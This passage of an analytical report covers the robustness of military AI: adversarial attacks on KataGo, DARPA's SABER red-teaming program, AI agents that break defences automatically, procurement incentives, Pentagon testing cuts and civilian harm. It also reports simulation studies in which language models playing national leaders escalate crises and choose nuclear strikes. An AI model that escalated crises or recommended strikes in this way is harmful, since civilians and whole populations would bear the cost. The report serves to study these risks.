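| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
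| Vision transformer | Retrained, ring trick | 65,536 | 78% |

Hardening made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it had time to search. But a tester could have reached very different conclusions depending on the attacker used. The hardened program would have looked invulnerable against the original attacker, and nine rounds of hardening would have looked nearly sufficient against the separately trained one at 4,096 steps. The new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, exploited a different flaw.

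A Go program should in some ways be easier to defend than a military system, because the attacker can make only legal moves and the program is already far better than its human opponents. In another way it is harder to defend, because the researchers' attackers could practise against a frozen copy of the program as much as they liked. An enemy who has not captured or copied a military system has to practise on a substitute.

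Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes few resources compared with finding it. The side that moved last therefore has the advantage. Once an army fields a system, the enemy can adapt to it and hold the advantage until the army's next update.

### From testing models to testing weapons

In the early 2020s, DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program funded research on defences and ways of testing them. It produced free software, including Armory, a test bed for attacks on models, and improvements to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that IBM started.

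Such tools test a model on a computer, while an enemy attacks a whole weapon in the field. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) is a presentation to possible contractors for a newer DARPA program. It reported that the Pentagon had no adequate tools or testing ground for red teams, the groups that play the enemy, to attack AI systems under realistic conditions. It also reported that no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying such teams.

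SABER is meant to build a red team that serves as a model for others and combines physical tricks, attacks on AI models, hacking and electronic warfare. Bastian, who manages the program, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the AI model. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the training data.

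The plan has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle crossing difficult terrain. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. In answers to bidders' questions, DARPA (2025) said that the experiments would include poisoned data, but did not guarantee that the defending team would retrain its system on any data the red team had planted.

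Bastian proposed to score the red team's effectiveness as

*R* = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

*P* is the share of normal performance the system keeps under attack. *T* and *C* are the time and money needed to create the attack, each converted to a common scale, and the three weights *θ* add up to one. The goal is to raise *R* (which here does not mean robust accuracy) to 40% above its starting value by the fourth experiment.

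Suppose the weights are equal, the vehicle keeps half its speed under attack, and *T* and *C* are both 0.5. *R* is then 2. If the team finds a way to do the same damage with *T* and *C* at about 0.29, *R* rises to about 2.8, which meets the goal. Rewarding cheap and quick attacks makes sense, since an enemy will prefer them too. But *R* measures how good the attackers have become, so meeting the goal would not mean that the vehicle had become safer.

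SABER is still under way. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. As of December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any results from the exercises, and some may stay secret. The most relevant American experiment has yet to provide public evidence of how well military AI withstands a skilled red team.

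The National Academies reached a similar view of Air Force testing in 2023. They found that research relied on standard datasets that were inadequate for simulating attacks in operations, that defences prepared for known attacks did not work against new ones, and that nobody understood well how attacks affect people who work with AI. They recommended research on both known and novel attacks, and close cooperation between red teams and the Air Force's ordinary testers.

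Less is public about equivalent programs elsewhere. Richard and colleagues included British and NATO practices in their review and found that the documented methods could not support broad claims about how agents will behave in the field. The Chinese drills that taught drone pilots to tell real targets from fake ones tested the pilots more than they tested any software.

### What a demanding evaluation needs

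A useful evaluation includes at least a threat model and a record of the red team's effort. Otherwise, "the red team failed" could mean that two people tried for an afternoon, or that twenty tried for a year with a copy of the software.

The red team should have better access to the system than the enemy is likely to have. Tramèr and colleagues read each defence's source code before attacking it. A military red team may have a few weeks, while an enemy may have years, and extra access partly makes up for the difference. Testing with that access also shows what could happen if the enemy captured a working copy.

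A test that gives the attacker full access to the model may exaggerate the danger. The National Academies considered attacks that require such access unlikely to be practical against well-protected Air Force systems, but also noted that an attack developed on an accessible model may transfer to a protected one. An army could run one test with full access and another with only what it thinks the enemy knows. Keeping the model secret helps a good deal if the system fails only the first test, but won't protect it if it fails both.

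Some of the trials have to be physical. Simulation can make a system look weaker than it is, as it did with the roof decals that had no detectable effect once printed. It can also miss tricks nobody thought to simulate, such as the Marines' somersaults.

Backdoors need a different approach, because testers can't try every pattern that might trigger one. The National Academies suggest that testers simulate a backdoor attack that makes the model fail, then check whether the software that monitors the model detects the failure. This test doesn't reveal whether an enemy has planted a real backdoor.

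Each update calls for new tests. An army that retrains a detector every month and wants 300 fresh trials each time needs 3,600 a year, which is a lot for testing offices that have recently lost staff. Some systems also change without an update. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of shipping across changes of watch. It passes on sensor observations and its own guesses without distinguishing between them. After a month it may behave differently from the system that passed the tests, although its version number is the same. Richard and colleagues suggest setting conditions under which test evidence expires and making somebody responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

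The units that play the enemy in exercises need decoys, jammers and time to study the system. Directive 3000.09 already calls for realistic tests of autonomous weapons against adversaries who adapt, but an opposing force with no means of deception can't provide such a test. These exercises also test the operators. If a decoy fools the detector but an analyst catches the mistake, the unit has still withstood the deception.

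A red team's discoveries may be hard to act on. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI systems, unlike much ordinary software, often contain flaws that nobody can patch. The army may then have to restrict where it uses the system, add another sensor or accept the risk. It also has to keep the list of flaws secret, since it would be very useful to an enemy.

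### When AI does the attacking

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence required its own careful analysis. AI agents can now do some of that analysis. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best agent broke 75% of defences presented as simplified exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. A stronger model broke 54% and 21% respectively. Agents have improved much since then, so these figures probably understate what they can do in late 2026.

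*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent-run system that attacks image classifiers and language models, and claims the system can cut the work from weeks to hours. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness*, used AI to attack automated defenders in a simulated company network. Language models alone could not sustain an attack through several stages. The researchers did better when a language model planned the attack and a second program, trained by trial and error, carried out the steps. SABER's planned end product is also an agent, which would recommend the attacks most likely to work against a given system.

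Automation could especially help the defender. When Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and its attackers in turn, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. If AI makes attacks much easier to find, developers can train systems against many more of them and test every update before it reaches the front.

The enemy can use the same tools, however, and needs to find only one flaw that the defender missed. For example, a system might have 100 flaws that are all equally easy to find. If the red team finds and fixes 90, and the enemy independently finds ten of the original 100, the chance that at least one of the enemy's ten is unfixed is about 67%. That chance falls to 10% if the red team fixes 99, and to 19% if the red team fixes only 90 but the enemy finds just two because it has no copy to practise on. Automated red teaming and secrecy therefore work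 well together, as long as the enemy doesn't obtain the model.

This example favors the defender because it assumes that a fix works and creates no new flaws. KataGo's developer fixed its weakness to one attacker's ring trick, but the program then lost to a variation of the trick. Automation also does little for physical trials, since somebody still has to paint the truck and fly the drone.

### What a test result can establish

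A successful attack in a test proves that a flaw exists and that an enemy with the same access could exploit it with no more resources than the testers used. If four engineers with a captured drone can defeat its detector in two weeks, a hostile state can probably do so too.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. It shows that the system resisted that team's methods, but it doesn't reliably establish the least effort an enemy would need, because an attacker with a better idea might succeed in an afternoon. Confidence can grow as stronger and more varied teams fail, but no formula like 3/*n* converts their failures into a probability.

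Tests are more informative when a buyer wants to compare two systems. The buyer can get usable estimates for the break-even formula by having the same red team attack an ordinary detector and a hardened one, with the same time and access and a new attack designed for each. Both estimates of accuracy under attack may still be too high. If the hardened system's estimate is inflated more, which is likely when the supplier designed the defence with the test in mind, hardening will look like a better purchase than it is.

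Testers can also support narrow claims. Richard and colleagues think evidence could support a claim about a limited mission, about how much an agent's results vary from run to run, or about rules that software enforces while the agent operates. Even if an army cannot show that a planning agent will always give sound advice under deception, it could show that the agent has no means of sending an order without an officer's approval, and have a red team spend a month trying to make it do so.

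## Do armed forces pay for robustness before an enemy exposes its absence?

Armed forces have little incentive to pay for robustness in peacetime, because buyers can see a system's accuracy in a demonstration but not how it would perform under attack. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where the Pentagon has pushed for faster adoption of AI and cut the office that oversees weapons tests.

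### Two bidders and a demonstration

Suppose two firms, Ash and Birch, offer an army a target detector. Ash's detector costs $8 million to build and finds 95% of the vehicles in a demonstration. Birch has hardened its detector, which raised the cost to $13 million and lowered the score to 88%. Under attack, Ash's detector would find 10% of the vehicles and Birch's 60%, but the demonstration doesn't include an attack. Birch seems to be charging more for a worse product, so it loses the contract.

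The army may make the same choice even if it knows that robustness matters. Suppose a hardened detector is worth $15 million to it and an ordinary one $9 million. Ash can claim that its detector is hardened too, and Birch's lower score doesn't prove that its own is, because poor engineering also lowers scores. If the army thinks each detector is equally likely to be hardened, it will pay at most $12 million for either. That is less than Birch's costs, so Birch withdraws and the army gets the ordinary detector.

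Economists call this adverse selection. It also happens with used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer too little for the good ones, so the owners of good cars stop selling them.

Birch's detector is worth $2 million more than it costs to build, and Ash's only $1 million more. A test that reliably distinguished between them would therefore be worthwhile if it cost less than $1 million. A guarantee would be harder to arrange, because the enemy may not attack until years after the sale. The supplier could then blame the weather or the operators. Without a test, Birch will probably spend its money on the demonstration next time.

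### How much money goes to AI security?

Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, estimated that less than 1% of AI research effort dealt with threats such as deceptive inputs and tampered training data (Strout, 2019, *The 3 major security threats to AI*).

This was a remark at a conference seven years ago. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure since, and public budgets are too vague to supply one. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, pointed out that in June 2026 the White House asked Congress for $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy" without specifying which capabilities it would buy. Lackey, who works for a company that sells military planning software, wanted a separate budget line for such software.

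Total spending has grown. The Pentagon had 254 AI contracts in 2022 and 1,319 in 2026 (Brookings, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*). It requested $54.6 billion for the next fiscal year for a single office that tests autonomous systems, up from $225.9 million (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask*, 2026).

Some precautions are cheap, so a small share of spending on security would not by itself prove neglect. But adversarial training can take five to ten times as much computation as ordinary training. If developers routinely hardened their models this way, security would probably take far more than 1% of the money.

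### What the Pentagon rewards

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon told its leaders to treat the risks of "not moving fast enough" as greater than those of "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment concerns an AI's goals, so this comparison does not directly rank speed above robustness.

One primary buying criterion in the strategy is whether the military can put a supplier's latest model into use within 30 days of its public release. Another is how a model scores on new benchmarks of "objectivity". Resistance to deception is not a stated criterion. The strategy describes commercial models as becoming "smarter and more robust every day", and newer language models do resist planted instructions better than older ones. But 30 days leaves little time to test a model against new attacks, let alone harden it.

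Future Pentagon funding for an AI system is to depend on its effect on missions as well as on how much people use it. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* is therefore slightly unfair when it criticises the Pentagon for now measuring success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. Judging systems by their effect on missions should favour robust ones in a war, but in peacetime a brittle system can do just as well by this measure.

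The strategy also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Directive 3000.09, which requires tests against adversaries who adapt, is Pentagon policy, not law, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. The US Navy has since adopted the same trade-off between speed and alignment in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

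President Trump gave robustness more weight in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. The memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review, and agencies must prioritize research on robustness if Congress provides the money.

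Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the memorandum as putting speed of adoption first, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards. Both readings are defensible, because the memorandum orders faster adoption and more assurance but has no rule for when a test would delay a delivery. A program manager who has to report monthly on speed will probably favour speed in such cases.

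### The office that oversees weapons tests

Operational tests can reveal some weaknesses that a demonstration does not. They are supposed to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group POGO. Congress created an independent Pentagon office to oversee these tests in 1983. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), lawmakers trace that decision to the failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun in tests and of the M16 rifle in Vietnam, where soldiers discovered the problem in combat.

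On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and to end its contractor support within a week. The office had 126 civilian positions at the time, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The official reasons, given in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), were to save more than $300 million a year and to remove redundant work that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons.

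The number of weapons programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 to 173. Even so, there are now nearly six programs per civilian position, compared with 2.5 per civilian employee before the cuts.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's spending watchdog, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programs, or programs in fields they did not know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months.

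Programs on a faster acquisition route receive even less scrutiny. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programs in February 2026. The office's staff warned that the armed services could use this route to avoid tests required by law.

By the end of July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website, according to the lawmakers' letter. Public test results help with the problem of hidden quality, because a supplier whose product does badly may lose other customers too. Congress may intervene. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill dated 8 December, has a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports.

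None of this shows that the cuts have caused a brittle AI system to reach troops, and much of the audit's evidence comes from staff who have an interest in their office's size. The National Academies had already found in 2023 that the Air Force's methods for testing AI under attack were inadequate. The people the Pentagon lost might have built a better safeguard, but the existing one was not known to work.

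### What Congress now requires

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the US defence act for fiscal year 2026, gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt an AI security policy covering threats such as model tampering, planted instructions and model extraction. It also required a report on gaps in current practice by 31 August 2026. The list of threats is not exhaustive, but it concentrates on attacks on software and does not mention painted trucks or other physical disguises.

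Under the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon must write security requirements for its AI contractors, covering risks such as poisoned data, tampering and theft. It must weigh the benefits of these requirements against the downsides of slowing AI development.

Such requirements could help Birch, because Ash could no longer win by skipping the same precautions. But they work only if an inspector can check compliance. Checking whether a supplier protects its training data is much easier than checking whether its detector will recognise a truck in a new disguise.

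Another part of the act could address that problem. The Pentagon has until June 2027 to complete a framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance, testing and security, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). If the standards require suppliers to report accuracy under attack by an independent red team, buyers will have a reason to pay for robustness. Standards that cover only accuracy on clean data will reinforce the existing bias toward it.

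### Can lower safety standards weaken an army?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that the race with China has led the United States to accept AI that its older safety standards would exclude. They start from risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which action is required. During the Cold War, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought engineers should estimate such risks and a democratic society should decide which to accept.

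Governments have not agreed on thresholds for AI, and Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have filled the gap with weaker standards of their own. In traditional engineering, for example, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. AI companies use the same term for much vaguer claims about what a model might do. A military official who sees the term may assume that the system has met the traditional engineering standard.

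Companies also present scores on general tasks as evidence that a model is fit for military use. Khlaaf and West contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve each design against requirements for its intended use instead of applying one test to every kind of vehicle. Like Ash's demonstration, a high score on a general benchmark does not guarantee that the system will work in a war.

They warn that lower thresholds would give adversaries weaknesses to exploit and make the systems unreliable, which would lead to military mistakes.

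Traditional standards are demanding. The least strict of the four levels the paper lists for safety functions allows failure in 1 to 10% of the cases where the function is needed. The most robust classifier of small photographs on RobustBench fails on about a quarter of attacked pictures. The comparison is rough because the levels were not designed for image classifiers under deliberate attack, but no detector that fails this often could serve as the only safeguard against a serious accident.

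The paper is more convincing about how weak standards let bad systems through than about the military consequences. It does not identify a battle that an army lost because it had lowered a threshold, or compare that danger with the harm from fielding a useful system late. A reconnaissance drone that misses a quarter of disguised trucks may still be much better than no drone.

### The case for fielding first

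Delays in fielding weapons can lead to deaths. GAO found in 2025 that 79 major American weapons programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. Programs often attribute delays to problems found in testing, but skipping the tests would leave those problems in place. GAO also recommends involving testers early, which should make faults cheaper to fix.

An army can learn things from contact with an enemy that its own tests miss. The United States tested the AIM-9P missile against American flares, so the tests did not show that Soviet flares would fool it. The January strategy relies on this kind of learning, with feedback from operators "within days not years" and updates that arrive faster than the enemy can adapt.

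In a hypothetical case, an ordinary detector is ready now and prevents ten casualties a month. After three months, the enemy learns to fool it, and it then prevents only two a month. A hardened detector takes six months longer to develop but prevents eight a month whatever the enemy does.

| Choice | Casualties prevented in one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|
| Field the ordinary detector and keep it | 48 | 72 |
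| Wait for the hardened detector | 48 | 144 |
| Field the ordinary detector, then replace it | 84 | 180 |

The best choice is to field the ordinary detector while developing the hardened one. The argument about delay therefore supports fielding a system early, but it is a poor reason not to pay for hardening. In peacetime, however, the ordinary detector keeps scoring well, and the budget for its replacement is easy to cut.

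Early fielding does give the enemy a chance to capture the ordinary detector and prepare tricks that may also work on its replacement.

### When does feedback arrive in time?

For a detector, the answer depends largely on how quickly the army reacts compared with the enemy. If the enemy changes its disguise every eight weeks and the army takes two weeks to notice and retrain the detector, the disguise fools it about a quarter of the time, rising to all the time if the army takes eight weeks.

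The case for fielding an imperfect model and improving it is strongest for cheap drones in a long war. Each failure loses one drone, video may show what went wrong, and the operators can try again the same day. Ukraine's drone units are in roughly this position, so an army like Ukraine's can reasonably take this approach, provided it can retrain the model quickly.

Retraining does not help if the drone's processor is too small to run a more robust model, or if the contract prevents the army from changing suppliers. The January strategy addresses part of this problem by requiring designs that let the military replace one component without the original contractor's help. This makes a bad purchase easier to reverse, which is especially valuable when buyers cannot judge quality in advance.

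If an enemy deceives a missile defence system on the first night of a short war, the army learns of the weakness too late to fix it. If a planning system relies on poisoned data, the army may never learn of the weakness, because it cannot trace the system's failures to the data. Being able to trace a failure to its source is one of the four conditions for enemy pressure to work. In both cases the army has to pay for hardening and hostile testing before the war, when it has the least evidence that they are needed.

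Better reporting of AI failures would help. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a Pentagon program for reporting, analysing and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with protection for people who disclose them, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). The program could share what one unit learns from a failure with every unit that uses the same model. But it would depend on somebody noticing the failure, and in peacetime only exercises with a capable opposing force are likely to produce many failures of the kind an enemy would cause.

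## Does hardening against an enemy also protect civilians and prevent escalation?

Hardening can protect civilians or endanger them, depending on which deception an army is trying to defeat. It does less to prevent escalation, because an enemy that would suffer from a wider war has no reason to exploit the weaknesses that could start one.

Enemy pressure improves a safety property only if four conditions hold, and the table applies them to five failures.

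| Failure | Does an adversary gain? | Can the adversary cause it? | Does it hurt the army in combat? | Can the army trace it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missile hits a decoy in a village | Yes | Yes | Yes, it wastes a missile | Usually, from the wreckage |
| A drone hits an ordinary farm lorry | Seldom | Sometimes | Hardly | Only if somebody investigates |
| The enemy provokes a strike that kills civilians | Yes, if outrage restrains the army | Yes | Indirectly | Often, because the enemy publicises it |
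| A false alarm widens the war | No | Only by accident | Yes, perhaps fatally | Probably not |
| A third party tricks two rivals into fighting | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Probably not |

### Decoys and hidden vehicles

An army that learns to recognise decoys fires at fewer of them, which protects people who live nearby. It may also hit fewer civilian vehicles, because some clues that distinguish a real tank from a dummy, such as heat in the right places, also distinguish a tank from a lorry. The benefit is smaller if the detector learns clues specific to one product, such as the seams of an inflatable dummy.

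Training a detector to find hidden vehicles can put civilians at greater risk. A detector typically scores each object on how much it resembles a military vehicle and flags the object if the score is above a threshold. Nets and paint lower the scores of real military vehicles. The quickest way to keep finding them is to lower the threshold, but then more civilian vehicles score above it too.

Suppose an area contains 100 military vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the civilian vehicles. When the enemy covers its vehicles with nets, the army lowers the detector's threshold to keep finding them, and the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged rises to 8%.

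| Situation | Military vehicles found | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nets, old threshold | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| Nets, old threshold | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Nets, lower threshold | 80 | 160 | 33% |

The lower threshold doubles the number of military vehicles found, but it also makes the detector flag 160 civilian vehicles instead of 20. A test that counted only the military vehicles found would record a success.

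An officer may still catch these mistakes before anyone fires. But an officer who used to spend a minute on each of 110 flags now has 240 to review in the same time, which leaves less than half a minute for each.

False targets also waste munitions, so the army has a selfish reason to avoid them, but that reason weakens as weapons get cheaper. Suppose a commander values destroying a military vehicle at $1 million and considers only money, not harm to civilians. Firing a $300,000 missile pays if the flag has more than a 30% chance of being correct, while firing a $3,000 drone pays if the chance is above 0.3%. At the lower flagging threshold, where one flag in three is correct, this commander would fire either weapon at everything on the list, including the 160 civilian vehicles.

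The army has better ways to find hidden vehicles than lowering the detector's threshold. It can retrain the detector on pictures of vehicles under nets, or check each detection with a second sensor, and either may restore detection with fewer false alarms. But hardening a detector through retraining often lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Retraining also takes time, whereas an operator can lower the threshold in a minute.

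### Enemies who hide among civilians

Some enemies pass themselves off as civilians. A system that learns to catch attack boats converted from fishing boats, for example, has to treat fishing boats as possible threats. A port that gets a false alarm, as Reifschneider's simulated port sometimes did, can send a patrol boat to look. If it sent an armed drone instead, it would kill people out fishing or sailing.

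An enemy may also want the army to kill civilians. Suppose it parks a rocket launcher beside a school. If the army holds its fire, the launcher survives, and if the army fires, the enemy gets photographs of dead children. A more robust launcher detector doesn't help, because the detector already correctly identifies the launcher. The army needs to know that the school is there and whether it is in use, and it needs a rule for how to respond.

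The argument from enemy deception partly covers civilian harm when the enemy provokes the strikes, provided that commanders care about the outcry, as some do. When General Stanley McChrystal took command in Afghanistan in 2009, he concluded that protecting the population was a paramount objective, according to Garamone's *DOD Issues Civilian Harm Mitigation, Response Instruction*. In a May report, the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, noted the Pentagon law-of-war manual's position that civilian harm frustrates the mission.

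If an army's leaders worry about public outcry over civilian deaths, its enemy has a reason to provoke it into strikes that kill civilians, and the army has a reason to resist the provocation. If the leaders ignore the outcry, the enemy gains less from provoking such strikes. This incentive to spare civilians is therefore weakest for the armies that civilians have most reason to fear.

### Can an army trace the harm it does?

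An army can correct its mistakes about civilians only if somebody finds out what happened. The United States built an organisation for this and then lost most of it. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) set out policy and procedures for preventing and responding to civilian harm. Congress requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

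The DoD Inspector General found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives in its action plan and partly completed the other four. That month, according to Just Security, senior officials asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to abolish the center and rescind the policy. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had already stopped paying for a database of civilian harm and had reassigned or lost many of the staff.

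The center shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The equivalent team at the US command for the Middle East went from ten people to one. By May 2026, US forces had used 13,629 munitions against Iran, and the head of that command knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties. Airwars, a British monitoring group, has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran since the war began. Some of those records may be mistaken, but without investigations the command cannot tell which, or learn from the accurate ones.

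The watchdog's findings are stronger evidence than The Intercept's interviews, which include a former official who was pushed out of the center. The watchdog also blames slow hiring and poor guidance from before the cuts, so the program already had problems. Military officials told the watchdog that losing the money and staff increases the risk to missions and to the department's own personnel. If they are right, protecting civilians and fighting well overlap more than the conditions suggest. The under secretary responsible for the policy nevertheless rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law.

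The center developed an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. That figure measures only speed, and a faster assessment does not protect civilians if it is wrong. The center also used Maven to advance a tool that gives commanders a fuller picture of the civilians around them, which one official called a "better layer of protection".

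In February 2026 a US attack on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Intercept does not give a cause or connect the attack to AI or deception, and it reports that the center's remaining staff may not investigate it. According to Lawfare, more than two dozen Democratic senators have called on the Pentagon to publish its investigation. Whatever caused the attack, their demand for an explanation did not depend on an enemy's skill at deception.

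### Why neither side may test for escalation

No sane nuclear power will search for ways to make its rival's warning system mistake an exercise for an attack. Each power may also avoid testing its own system for this fault, because a realistic test would require troops to imitate preparations for an attack, which the rival might see and misread. Admitting to a flaw in its warning system might also make a government look weak. Nobody can compare test results with real nuclear wars between states, because there have been none.

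Hardening against a surprise attack could make false alarms more common, just as lowering the detector's threshold did. Suppose a real attack comes once a century, and a warning system catches every one but also gives a false alarm once a decade. Ten alarms out of eleven are then false. If the rival gets better at hiding its preparations, and the owner lowers the threshold in response, making false alarms eight times as frequent, 80 alarms out of 81 are false. Officers with a few minutes to respond might not keep those odds in mind.

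A third party, such as a small state or a terrorist group, might gain if two great powers fought, and could plant false reports that one of them was preparing to strike. Some defences against ordinary enemy deception, such as recording where each report came from, would help. But a red team that copies the main rival's methods may never test the system against a third party impersonating that rival.

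Escalation can also happen without deception. In a 2018 white paper, EFF, an American digital-rights group, warned that automated systems on opposing sides could react to each other and start a conflict by accident. It compared this to the 2010 stock-market crash, which one trader helped cause by interacting with trading algorithms. Markets can usually recover from such a crash, but a war may be harder to reverse.

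A simple model shows how two AI systems could escalate without either being deceived. They take turns recommending an alert level, and each reads the other side's level accurately and recommends one 20% higher. After ten recommendations, the level is about six times as high as at the start. If each recommended a level 10% lower than the other side's, it would instead fall to about a third of its starting value. Making the systems harder to fool would not change either result, because the percentage is a policy that somebody has to choose, not an error in what the systems observe.

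### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how language models behave in crises by having them play the leaders of imaginary countries. In each run, one model controlled eight nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios.

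All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly by the end. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear actions made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario and about the same share of Llama 2's, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time. These models are long out of date, but the study's design influenced later work.

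In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step, and the simulation randomly escalated it to represent an accident. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

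GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

Without a deadline, Claude escalated readily and won every game against the other models, while the more restrained GPT-5.2 won none. This counts against the idea that competition makes AI safe, because an army that chose its adviser by results in such games would have rejected the restrained model. The game's rules defined winning, and a real country might not regard territory won through nuclear strikes as a victory. But if armies reward models for winning simulated crises, they may select for escalation.

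The accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident, and its opponent saw what looked like a deliberate move. Resistance to deception would not have helped the opponent, because the move had really happened and only the intention behind it was unclear.

### Why the answers vary

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Each model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

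The advice was unstable. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in policy, since some states do threaten early nuclear use.

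When a model's answers vary between runs, testers can easily miss dangerous advice. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five runs of a question, a tester who asks once will miss it 80% of the time. Asking five times lowers the chance of missing it to 33%, and asking 20 times lowers it to about 1%.

Language can affect a model's advice as much as repetition can. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When its side was winning, instructing it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93% to 37%, with the question still in English. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

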